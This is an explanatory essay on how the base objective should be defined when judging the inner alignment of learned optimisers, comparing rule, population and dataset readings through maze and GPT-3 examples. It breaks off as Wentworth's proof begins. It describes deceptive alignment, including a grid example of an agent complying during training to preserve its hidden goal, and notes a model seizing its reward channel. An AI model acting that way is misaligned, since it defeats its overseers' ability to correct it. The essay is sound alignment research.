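# How to define the base objective when judging the inner alignment of learned optimisers

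## What is a base objective, and why is its definition disputed?

The base objective is the criterion a training process uses to select one model over another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term in discussing trained models that have objectives of their own. The paper defines the inner alignment problem as the task of making such a model's objective agree with the base objective. Judging whether the two agree requires a definite base objective, but researchers have not settled how to define it. Some treat it as a rule that can score any behaviour in any situation, while others treat it as a measure of how well a model did on its training data.

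### Training as selection by a score

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the standard exercise of telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, so the task is to find a map from those numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The programmer chooses the map's general form, usually a neural network, and training sets its many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters is a different model. A loss function compares a model's answers with the correct labels and returns a number, which is lower for better answers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Training could produce a vast number of different models, and the loss largely determines which one it does produce.

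Low loss on the available pictures does not show that a network will do well on new ones, since it could have memorised every picture it was given. Hanada explains that practitioners therefore split the data into a training set, which they use to fit the parameters, and a test set, which they use only to measure the result.

Learning theory adds a further ingredient: a probability distribution over possible inputs, from which the examples in the dataset are random draws. In the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, ℓ(h, x) is the loss of a model h on an example x, and D is the distribution. The goal is a model with a low expected loss,

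$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\ell(h, x),$$

although the learner has only a finite sample from D to work with. It is easy to run these things together, because people call all of them "the loss". A single picture has a loss. A dataset has an average loss, which a computer can work out exactly. A distribution has an expected loss, which one can usually only estimate.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua hold that the loss function and the data distribution together specify the objective of learning. A cow detector shows why the distribution matters. If its makers train and test it only on cows in grassy fields, it may come to rely on the grass and then miss a cow on sand, even if the loss function was right. Testing would not reveal the problem, because the test set also contains only cows in grassy fields.

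The same terms apply to other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that acts in an environment, and a reward function scores what happens. Training adjusts the agent to increase its expected return, which is roughly the total reward it collects on average. Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, and the loss is higher when the model gives the actual next word a lower probability.

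### Models that search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on how a system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle. The person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the parameters, and in this framework it is called the *base optimiser*. Most of the networks it produces are more like the bottle cap. An image classifier, for example, has low error because training selected it for that, and it need not run any search of its own.

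A network could, however, come to run an optimisation process, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the one it predicts will turn out best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimiser*. The term uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below instead of above. It refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden within it.

Why would training produce such a thing? Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a search would add nothing there. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 combined learned rules of thumb with a search that programmers had written in by hand. Hubinger and colleagues make the point with a toy formula. Suppose that the base optimiser has an amount P of optimisation to spend, and that it costs f(x) to build a model which can itself apply an amount x to whatever situation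 it meets. If there are N situations that each need a different policy, the base optimiser can divide only what remains among them, and each situation receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the model's own search accounts for most of the optimisation. The paper presents this as a sketch with many simplifications. In its assessment, the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

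When a model searches, there are two criteria to distinguish. The paper defines the base objective as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems". The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the mesa-optimiser uses to select between possible outputs. Programmers choose the base objective, either by writing it down or by training another model to supply it. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training found that produced good scores.

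The paper also defines a *behavioural objective*, the one a system appears to pursue based only on its behaviour. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from that behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense (a bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap), but the concept is informative only for systems whose behaviour results from a search.

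"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses biological evolution as an illustration, but only as an analogy. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for spreading their genes. It produced human brains, which plan how to get food, company and comfort. A couple who decide not to have children may meet their own objectives very well while doing very badly by evolution's.

### Inner alignment and pseudo-alignment

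The distinction between the objectives splits the problem of getting a system to do what its designers want into two parts. *Outer alignment* means that the base objective matches the designers' intentions. *Inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

By 2020, some writers were using the second term more loosely, for any case in which a model's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. Hubinger, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, reserved it for the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) compares the mesa-objective with the *intended* objective. The two definitions agree if the reward function captures the intention perfectly, which the survey assumes when it introduces the problem. If the reward function is flawed, a model can match it exactly and still miss the intention.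 That model would be inner aligned under Hubinger's definition but not under the survey's.

For Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimiser is *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not robustly on data that may come later, whether in testing, in use or in further training. Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. The base objective is a reward function,

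$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

and on these mazes it gives the same scores as an alternative,

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Suppose someone then puts the trained agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to a blue door, it is robustly aligned. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned. If it reaches neither, it has failed in competence. "Risks from Learned Optimization" treats pseudo-alignment as a concern because the agent keeps all its skill at solving mazes and applies it to the wrong goal.

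Training cannot rule this out by rewarding good performance, because it scores only what a model does. The paper puts the relation into two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The mesa-optimiser picks the policy that is best by its own objective, and the base optimiser picks parameters by how well the resulting policy scores. The mesa-objective therefore affects the base optimiser's choice only through the behaviour it produces. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else does, and that the base objective rewards light. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises light will press the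 button equally often, so selecting by score favours neither. Hubinger told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that the outcome in such cases is determined by the training process's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one model over another that fits the data equally well.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of pseudo-alignment, and they illustrate the proxy and suboptimality kinds with a cleaning robot:

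- *Proxy alignment*: the mesa-optimiser pursues something that goes along with the base objective in training, such as the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, and in use it may scatter the dust again so as to have more to sweep.
- *Approximate alignment*: the mesa-objective is nearly the base objective, with some error because the network cannot represent the base objective exactly.
- *Suboptimality alignment*: the model does well in training only because of a defect in its own reasoning, like a robot that minimises the amount of stuff in existence and cleans diligently because it wrongly represents the dirt it removes as destroyed.
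- *Deceptive alignment*: the model represents the base objective, and the fact that training will modify it if it scores badly, and so it scores well for as long as that threat lasts while its mesa-objective remains something else.

Deception during training could help an agent achieve its mesa-objective. Suppose an agent moves on a grid for five episodes, and training can change it only after each of the first two. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

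### What the wording leaves open

Defining the base objective as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using" ties it to what happened in training. In the maze example, gradient descent adjusted the agent's parameters using its scores on a particular set of mazes. Every door in those mazes was red, so no score for a blue door helped select the agent, and "reach a door" and "reach something red" describe the selection equally well. Hanada summarises the usual view of the problem in the same terms, saying that the mesa-objective and the loss only have to agree on the training data.

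In the maze example, pseudo-alignment requires the mesa-objective and the base objective to differ in front of a blue door, so both must assign a value there. Hubinger and colleagues get this value by writing the base objective as a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for a door of any colour. A programmer may well have written exactly that function, in which case anyone can compute the value of a blue door. But the agent was selected by that code together with a set of red-door mazes.

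The rest of the 2019 paper does not decide between these ideas. It says that in reinforcement learning the base objective is generally the expected return, but neither this statement nor the paper's two-line formula specifies the distribution over which the expectation is taken. Elsewhere the paper equates the base objective with "the specified loss function". Its discussion of which tasks produce mesa-optimisers lists the training distribution and the base objective function as separate components, which suggests that the objective does not contain the distribution. A later post, EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, instead treats the base objective as a function of the network's parameters with "all the training data baked in".

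Daniel Kokotajlo raised the difficulty for a real system in the forum post *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to predict the next word of texts from a large dataset. Its base objective could be defined as predicting the next word of any text, of typical internet text from 2019, or of a random sample from that dataset. Kokotajlo thought the last option best matched what OpenAI had done. But that option leaves GPT-3's performance undefined on any prompt outside the dataset, which makes pseudo-alignment impossible by definition.

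*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* describes a second obstacle. The base objective ranks whole systems, while the mesa-objective ranks the outputs of one system, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to "agree" on any data. One commenter suggested assuming that each task has its own score for outputs, and that the base objective averages those scores over a distribution of tasks. The mesa-objective can then be compared with the scores, task by task. This fits well with gradient descent, which evaluates models through their outputs on particular inputs. But the suggestion assumes a distribution, and the dispute is about whether the base objective includes one, and if so, which.

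Suppose an agent that always succeeded in mazes with red doors walks past a blue door to a red object. Its designers will be disappointed however the base objective is defined, but whether the agent has also failed by that objective depends on the definition. The base objective could be the scoring rule alone, which applies to any maze; the expected score over some population of mazes, which may or may not include blue doors; or the score on the mazes used in training.

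## Which definitions of the base objective are possible?

Kokotajlo's question about GPT-3 came with four candidate answers. All of them are versions of "predict the next word", and they differ in the kind of text the model is supposed to be reading:

- any text at all
- typical internet text from 2019
- a weighted random sample from dataset D, the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3
- a weighted random sample from only the parts of D that GPT-3 actually saw, with weights that match how often it saw them

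Kokotajlo noticed that the reason for preferring dataset D, its closeness to what OpenAI had done, favours the data actually seen even more. (Hubinger replied that this was the wrong question to ask about GPT-3.)

The text a company collects can differ greatly from the text it trains its model on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, held 410 billion tokens and supplied 60 per cent of the training examples, so training covered less than half of it. Wikipedia held only 3 billion tokens, and training went through it more than three times. OpenAI deliberately sampled more often from the sources it rated higher.

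One commenter argued that the last two candidates are the same, because researchers use "the GPT-3 training data" to mean the data GPT-3 saw. On this view, pages that OpenAI collected but never used are not training data. Kokotajlo agreed that the difference was one of wording. Someone could still count the unused pages, but D would then be the population that training sampled from instead of a record of the data it used.

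### The readings as formulas

Let x be an input and a the model's output on it. A scoring rule r(x, a) assigns higher numbers to better outputs, so the negative of a loss is a scoring rule. In the maze example, x is a maze, a is the route the agent takes, and r is 1 if the route reaches a door and 0 if not. In next-word prediction, x is a piece of text together with the word that came next, a is the probabilities the model gave to possible next words after seeing only the text, and r is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word.

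On the *rule reading*, the base objective is r itself:

$$r(x, a) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } a \text{ on which } r \text{ has a value}.$$

On the *population reading*, it is the expected score of a policy π when inputs come from a population P:

$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[r(x, \pi(x))\big].$$

On the *dataset reading*, D consists of the inputs x₁ to xₙ that training used, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, and the base objective is

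$$J_D(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, r(x_i, \pi(x_i)).$$

Kokotajlo's "any text" is the rule reading, "typical internet text from 2019" is a population reading, and "the data actually seen" is the dataset reading. Under the dataset reading, a Wikipedia passage used three times in GPT-3's training has three times the weight of a web page used once. The dataset formula is the population formula with this weighted dataset in place of P. The two readings differ because the population people have in mind usually also includes inputs that were never used in training.

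Published definitions support different readings. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, describes the base objective as the "initial set of goals or tasks" that programmers give a system to optimise, without mentioning data. It also describes inner alignment as the system achieving its training objectives in operation, which makes sense only if those objectives still give a score outside training. Hubinger and colleagues write that current methods evaluate models on training data "according to the base objective function", which suggests that the objective is something one applies to data and so fits the rule reading. But they also say that the base objective in reinforcement learning is the expected return, which fits the reading of the objective as an average.

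Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a variant with several populations. They doubt that a single loss and a single distribution can capture what designers want, and so they use a family of requirements, each with its own loss function, data distribution and limit on acceptable loss. With k requirements, this comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_j}\,\ell_j(h, x) \le \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, k.$$

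The base objective could include separate requirements for mazes with red doors and mazes with blue doors. Doing well at red doors would then not make up for failing at every blue one, as it can when results are averaged over all mazes and blue doors are rare.

Leo Gao's post for EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, moves the other way and takes the inputs out of sight altogether. Gao was writing about whether a model could influence its own training, and for that purpose made the base objective a function L from the parameters θ to a number. In the simplest case,

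$$L(\theta) = J_D(\pi_\theta).$$

The data are fixed inside L, so its only input is a setting of the parameters. If two agents behave identically in every training maze, L gives them the same value, even if one would walk to a blue door in some other maze and the other would walk past it. L also cannot score a particular route through a particular maze, because it does not take mazes or routes as input.

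Gao's version does have room for something that the other formulas leave out. Many training runs add a penalty for large parameters, which practitioners call regularisation, so that the quantity gradient descent works on is

$$L(\theta) = J_D(\pi_\theta) - \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This term helps to select the model, so the 2019 definition of the base objective arguably includes it. But Gao also considers requiring that an objective be indifferent between models that behave the same on all inputs. The penalty breaks that condition, since two networks can behave identically with parameters of different sizes. It also does not rank outputs, so a mesa-objective has nothing in it to match.

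### Two agents in 1,100 mazes

Suppose a training run uses 1,000 equally weighted mazes. Every door in them is red, and nothing else is. Another 100 mazes have a blue door and a red ball. One agent always reaches a door, and another always reaches something red. The scoring rule still gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 for anything else.

| Agent | r in each training maze | r in each blue-door maze | J_P if P has no blue doors | J_P if 0.1% of P has blue doors | J_D |
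|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-seeking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red-seeking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The rule gives the red-seeking agent a zero in each of the 100 new mazes. The dataset score, J_D, is a perfect 1 for both agents, and it would stay at 1 whatever either of them did in front of a blue door, because the sum doesn't include the new mazes.

The result of the population reading depends on P. If P were all 1,100 mazes in equal shares, the red-seeking agent would score 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. But the probability that 1,000 random draws from this population would all have red doors is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², so it is not credible that the training mazes were drawn at random from it. If blue doors make up 0.1 per cent of P, the chance of 1,000 red doors in a row is about 37 per cent, and at 0.3 per cent it is 5 per cent. If P is the population from which the training data were independently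 drawn at random, we should therefore expect blue doors to be very rare in it. The red-seeking agent's expected score will then be close to perfect even though it fails at every blue door.

A small change to the numbers can reverse the ranking. Suppose the door-seeking agent gets lost in 1 per cent of mazes of either kind, while the red-seeking agent never gets lost. On the training data, the door-seeking agent scores 0.99 and the red-seeking agent scores 1. If 0.1 per cent of the population has blue doors, their scores on the population are 0.99 and 0.999, so the red-seeking agent is still ahead. The door-seeking agent scores higher only if more than 1 per cent of the population has blue doors.

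The red-seeking agent scores higher in 10 training mazes and the door-seeking agent scores higher in 99 blue-door mazes, so the scoring rule r cannot determine which agent is better overall without a decision about how much each maze counts. This is a weakness of the rule reading as an account of selection, because gradient descent had to trade off performance on some inputs against performance on others, and r does not specify how to weigh them. The training weights specify this, which is why the dataset reading is closest to the literal wording of the 2019 definition.

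### A prompt from after the training data

Language models raise the same issue with dates. An invented news report from March 2021 opens with "Speaking at the White House on Wednesday, President", and the next word is "Biden". Suppose the same opening in internet text from 2019 continues with "Trump" 90 per cent of the time, "Biden" 1 per cent of the time, and something else the other 9 per cent. Model A has learnt exactly these proportions, while model B guesses that the text is more recent. The losses below are in bits (base-2 logarithms), with all other words counted as a single outcome.

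| Model | "Trump" | "Biden" | Another word | Loss on the actual word | Expected loss if the text is from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 6.64 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.87 |

On the rule reading, only the loss on "Biden" counts, and model B does far better. If the base objective is to predict the next word of typical 2019 text, model A does better, and its prediction has the lowest possible expected loss. Someone who calls A's answer a failure is using the rule reading, perhaps without noticing.

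With the date "10 March 2021" at the top of the report, the rule works as before, but the population of 2019 texts contains hardly anything that starts this way, apart from some fiction and a few forecasts. If such prompts make up one part in a trillion of P, the 5.9-bit gap between the two models makes their expected losses differ by about 6 × 10⁻¹² bits, so J_P is practically the same for both.

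Kokotajlo's phrasing allows another use of the population. The model is to predict the next word *on the supposition* that it is reading typical 2019 text, and one can make that supposition about the very prompt in question instead of averaging over all prompts. The score would then come from the conditional probability

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{P(\text{prompt followed by word})}{P(\text{prompt})}.$$

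This gives the 90, 1 and 9 per cent above for the undated opening. But even this more generous version of the population reading is undefined for a prompt that never occurs in P, because it gives zero divided by zero.

Researchers do apply the rule to text from long after a model's training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text that they had filtered to keep only what dates from 1700 to 1913. To see whether it knew of anything later, they took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave the model each event's description and year, and measured how surprising it found them, in bits per byte:

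$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \cdot \text{length in bytes}}.$$

NLL is the sum of the model's losses over all tokens of the description and year, in natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. For TypewriterLM and other models with historical cutoffs, the loss began to rise around the cutoff date and was higher overall for events after it. For Llama 3.1, which was trained on modern text, the loss stayed flat and fell slightly for recent decades.

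The formula can evidently be evaluated for an event of 2025 even if the model's training text was meant to stop in 1913. If the base objective is defined over a population P, and P is English writing from 1700 to 1913, then none of the 2,344 descriptions belongs to P, including those of eighteenth-century events, because modern Wikipedia editors wrote them all.

TypewriterLM also shows how a dataset can differ from the population its makers had in mind. Luo and colleagues filtered their largest source by each item's main date, which for a journal can be the year the series began, so later volumes of long-running journals could get past the filter. They traced two of the model's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Predicting the text of those volumes is part of the base objective if the objective is defined over the dataset,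 but not if it is defined over writing from before 1914.

### Reward as a function and reward as a signal

In reinforcement learning, the word "reward" has two meanings, and they lead to different base objectives. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. In the mathematical sense, a reward function gives a number to any trajectory, often by adding up a reward r for each step with a discount γ that makes later steps count for less:

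$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

In Hubinger and colleagues' notation, the symbol for the base objective can represent discounted reward, negative loss or a measure of fitness. The reward function R is defined even for trajectories that no agent has followed, and it remains defined after someone deletes the training code.

Reward is also something that happens in a computer. In the maze, a sensor at the door might send a reading to a program, which writes a number to memory. The training code fetches that number and adjusts the agent's parameters. In an ordinary training episode, this signal equals R(τ). In other cases it does not:

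| Event | Function R | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches a door during training | 1 | 1 |
| The agent sets off the sensor without reaching a door | 0 | 1 |
| The agent reaches a door after engineers have switched off the training code | 1 | none |

Kokotajlo pointed out that if the base objective is the return a model actually receives, a deployed model whose parameters no longer change gets no return unless it can persuade people to start training it again. A model whose objective was to maximise the reward signal would also have a reason to seize control of its reward channel, unlike a model whose objective was R.

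The signal is a better account than R of what selected the agent, because gradient descent uses the number in memory, including any errors in it. If the sensor failed in 20 of the 1,000 training mazes, a door-seeking agent that reached every door would have a dataset score of 0.98 from the signals and of 1 from R. But people who ask whether an agent "really" pursues the reward function after training usually mean R, because the signal is no longer there to compare with. One can also define a rule that scores the signal, by including the computer in the trajectory and reading the number in its memory. This rule differs from R, and the two agree in training only as long as the sensor works and nobody tampers with it.

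### Can a score for systems agree with a score for outputs?

The author of *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* argues that comparing the base objective with a mesa-objective makes no sense in general, whatever data one has in mind. Let X be the set of task instances, such as positions in the board game Go, and let S be the set of systems that training searches through. A system m in S turns a position x into a move m(x). The base objective f gives a number to each system. If m is a mesa-optimiser, it finds its move by searching some internal space Σ, perhaps of plans, for whatever scores high on its mesa-objective g. So

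$$f : S \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad g : \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}.$$

One function takes systems as input and the other takes plans, so there is no input on which to compare their results. The author therefore objects to calling the difference between them a "gap", which implies that a clever idea might close it, and rejects the possibility of robust alignment. On this view, whoever trains a mesa-optimiser has to accept that it pursues an objective nobody explicitly designed. The post suggests dropping robust alignment from the framework and keeping revised versions of proxy alignment and approximate alignment as the best one could hope for.

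As written, Hubinger's 2020 clarification does not avoid the objection. It requires the best policy for the mesa-objective to be "impact aligned" with the base objective for a system to be inner aligned. But it defines impact alignment only in relation to people, as not taking actions that humans would judge to be bad. It leaves open what it would mean for a policy to be impact aligned with a loss function.

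Commenters offered several ways around the problem. One compared a robot whose goal is a world made of paperclips with a robot whose goal is a world made of staples. Each searches over its own actions, so their objectives also apply to different things, but it would be odd to conclude that their goals don't conflict. Both robots are trying to change the same world, and we can describe each robot's goal with a utility function over *states of the world*. In the maze, the state at the end of an episode could be "agent at the blue door" or "agent at the red ball", and both the reward function and the agent's objective can rank these states.

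This works well for robots and mazes. It is harder to apply to GPT-3, because the log loss scores a list of probabilities against a word and does not obviously rank states of the world. Another commenter noted that the base objective usually evaluates the world as people or the training set-up describe it, while a mesa-objective evaluates things in the model's own representation of the world. Comparing the two objectives therefore requires someone to translate between these descriptions. For example, if the agent represents a door as "tall rectangle with a handle", the comparison depends on whether that counts as a door.

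A more formal reply compares the two as utilities over *outputs*. It assumes a function φ that turns the internal plan the model settles on into an output, so that

$$m(x) = \varphi\Big(\arg\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} g_x(\sigma)\Big),$$

with a subscript on g because the value of a plan depends on the situation. The mesa-objective then gives each output o the value of the best plan that leads to it:

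$$u_m(x)(o) = \max_{\sigma:\, \varphi(\sigma) = o} g_x(\sigma).$$

An output that no plan leads to gets a value of minus infinity. On the other side, the reply assumes that the base objective is an average of some utility u* for each output on each task, over a distribution ν:

$$f(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}\big[u^*(x)(m(x))\big].$$

Now u_m and u* both take a task and an output. Suppose a blue-door maze offers three outputs: walk to the door, walk to the red ball, or stay put. The reward function gives them 1, 0 and 0. The red-seeking agent's objective gives them 0, 1 and 0, so the two differ. In a training maze, where the outputs are to walk to the red door or stay put, both give 1 and 0.

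The commenter proposed measuring the distance between the two utilities, but a difference in the numbers need not be a difference in what the agent wants. An agent that gives 10 points to a door and 3 to anything else makes the same choices as one that gives 1 and 0. Comparing how the two utilities rank outputs avoids this problem. Hubinger and colleagues had already mentioned a similar test from a 2018 study, in which Borja Ibarz and others plotted a learned reward against the true reward for the same trajectories. They treated a steady rise of one with the other as a sign of alignment, whatever the scales.

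Another option is to use the base objective only to score whole systems. Another commenter suggested keeping the model's search procedure fixed, replacing its goal, and checking whether f would rise. If it would, the original goal was not fully aligned with f. For example, the red-seeking agent's goal could be changed from "reach something red" to "reach a door". If 0.1 per cent of the population has blue doors, this raises the expected score from 0.999 to 1, while the dataset score stays the same. As the commenter admitted, the test assumes that a model's goal can be cleanly separated from the procedure that searches for ways to achieve it, which may not be true of a trained network.

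Hubinger's clarification rests on comparing *optimal policies*, and one can repair it by replacing "impact aligned" with a high score on f. One finds the policy that would be best by the mesa-objective, then scores that policy with the base objective. This works because f accepts policies as input, and the two-line formula in Hubinger and colleagues already has this structure. An advantage over observing the actual model is that the model's mistakes don't affect the score. The cleaning robot that wrongly believes it is destroying dirt would lose its good score, because the best policy for minimising the amount of stuff in existence is not to clean.

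But an objective can have many optimal policies. In a maze with a blue door and no red objects, the red-seeking agent's objective gives 0 to every route, so going to the door and standing still are both optimal. Whether the agent counts as aligned in that maze depends on which optimal policy one picks. The opposite problem arises with the button and the lamp, where two different goals share an optimal policy as long as the wiring doesn't change.

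One reader thought the objection must prove too much. Their example was a tiny environment with three states, and a table that lists, for each state and action, how much reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. A standard learning method will fill in the table correctly after enough practice, and the system has then surely learnt its base objective in any useful sense. The example works because the reward function scores each step and training can visit every state, so experience determines every entry in the table. The statement that f ranks systems includes neither condition.

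The objection is correct that the 2019 definitions do not specify how to make the comparison, but it does not show that comparison is impossible. Its author concedes that one might define agreement only for some explicit class of base objectives. Objectives that average a score over inputs are such a class, and they include ordinary training losses.

### Which readings supply a score for each input

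Comparing utilities over outputs requires knowing u*, and the readings differ in how much of it they specify. The rule reading specifies all of it, since u*(x)(a) is r(x, a). This also holds for blue-door mazes and prompts from 2021, provided r is defined there.

With an average, one can work backwards. Change a policy's output on a single input x from a to a′ and leave everything else as it was. If P gives that input a probability P(x), the expected score changes by

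$$P(x)\,\big[r(x, a') - r(x, a)\big].$$

If P(x) is greater than zero, the sign of the change shows which output is better, so J_P fixes the ranking of outputs on every input the population contains. If P(x) is zero, the change is zero for any r. For example, rewriting the rule to reward red balls in all mazes outside the population would leave every policy's J_P score unchanged. J_P therefore does not determine u* on those inputs.

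The same is true of the dataset formula, with the weight wᵢ in place of P(x). If an agent walks away from the door in one of the 1,000 training mazes, J_D drops by 0.001, but if it does so in a blue-door maze, J_D does not change. Applying the reward function r to the blue-door maze by hand gives a value of r, not of J_D, which is the base objective under the dataset reading.

Gao's function of the parameters makes even the training inputs harder to recover. A network uses the same parameters in every maze, so there may be no setting that changes its route in only one maze. In that case, L gives only the combined effect of several changes, and a gain of 0.001 in one maze can cancel out a loss of 0.001 in another.

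## If the base objective covers only the training data, can a model be misaligned with it elsewhere?

On the dataset reading, an agent's behaviour in front of a blue door doesn't affect its score. Kokotajlo went further, concluding that if the base objective makes sense only for the training data, inner alignment failure is impossible by definition. That would be odd, because Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "pseudo-alignment" to describe models that do well in training and go wrong afterwards.

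### The argument step by step

1. The base objective is the weighted score on the data used in training.
2. It therefore gives no value to an output on any other input.
3. Two objectives disagree about an input only if both give values to outputs on it.
4. A pseudo-aligned model has a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective on the training data and disagrees with it somewhere else.
5. So no model is pseudo-aligned.

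According to Kokotajlo in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, an inner alignment failure in GPT-3 would require some use in which the model did significantly worse, by the base objective, than it did in training. If the base objective covers only the training data, it gives no score for performance outside that data, so the comparison can't be made.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that a model trained this way is aligned. Robust alignment requires agreement across distributions, which is impossible if the base objective is undefined outside the training data, so even the door-seeking agent is not robustly aligned. The argument also does not rule out mismatches on the training data. A mesa-optimiser whose objective is only approximately right may lose points in the training mazes, where the base objective does apply, and so still be misaligned with it.

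Rejecting the third premise would make any model with preferences outside its training data misaligned. If an agent that wants red balls disagrees with an objective that gives them no value, then the door-seeking agent disagrees with it too, because it prefers blue doors and the dataset score does not rank outcomes in blue-door mazes. *Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what training optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for, if anything. On the dataset reading, the two agents have different goals but share the purpose of doing well in the same 1,000 mazes, and that purpose gives no grounds for calling either goal wrong.

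The first premise is a choice of definition. The second needs more care, because people use it to express two different claims.

### Undefined or irrelevant

"The base objective gives no value there" can mean either that no score exists for the new input or that a score exists but the base objective does not depend on it.

The loss for the network that tells dogs from cats compares the network's answer with a label. A new photograph of a dog has no loss until someone labels it, which anyone can do at a glance. A photograph of a fox has no correct label, because the only options are 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, so the network's performance on it is undefined unless someone changes the task. Next-word prediction has similar gaps. GPT-3's loss is defined on a newspaper report from 2021, which contains an actual next word at every point, but not on half a sentence that a user types as a prompt,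 because no actual next word follows it.

Unlike the fox example, the blue-door maze has a well-defined score for the agent's behaviour. The red-seeking agent's route to the red ball scores 0, but J_D contains no term for that route.

J_D has a value for every policy, including the red-seeking agent's. It is undefined only for a single route through a maze that was not used in training.

If the base objective covers only the training data, the agent's scores of zero in blue-door mazes don't count towards it, even if engineers calculate them. To make them count, engineers would have to add those mazes to the training data, which would create a new dataset and so, on this reading, a new base objective.

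### What signal would the model have received?

One respondent to Kokotajlo accepted the dataset reading and its consequence, though they considered the consequence harmless. There is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received for a text outside its training data, but we can still ask what signal it *would* have received if OpenAI had trained it on that text.

For the maze, this means imagining that the unchanged training code ran on a blue-door maze and reading off the reward. The door-seeking agent would have received 1 and the red-seeking agent 0. The engineers can then say that training would have pushed against the red-seeking agent's behaviour, which is most of what people mean when they call it pseudo-aligned. A similar definition in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* counts an AI as inner aligned if it robustly tries to maximise the reward from a "reward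 provision process", including in novel circumstances.

However, this reply concedes a lot. J_D is 1 for both agents, so the verdict against one of them must come from applying the scoring rule in the training code to a maze that training did not use. Defenders of the dataset reading can still call J_D the base objective, but they will then need another name for the standard that makes red-seeking a mistake. Inner alignment will mean agreement with that standard, so their position will be in substance the rule reading.

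The reply also makes the verdict depend on a hypothetical training run whose details someone has to fill in. This is easy for the maze, but suppose a nurse types half a question about a drug dose into GPT-3. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a text that began this way, the text might have continued with a pharmacist's correct answer or a wrong guess from a web forum, and each would have given a different training signal. As the commenter admitted, there is no answer in the actual world, so two people who imagine different training runs can disagree about the model's alignment while agreeing about everything that happened to it.

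### Wentworth's proof

The alignment researcher John Wentworth started from a similar definition but reached a different conclusion. In the forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), Wentworth argued that models can fail outside the training distribution, but that these failures are failures of *outer* alignment. The proof relies on irrelevance, and it holds whether or not every deployment input has a well-defined score.

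The objective in the proof is the expected reward over the training distribution. This is a population reading, with the population limited to what training draws from:

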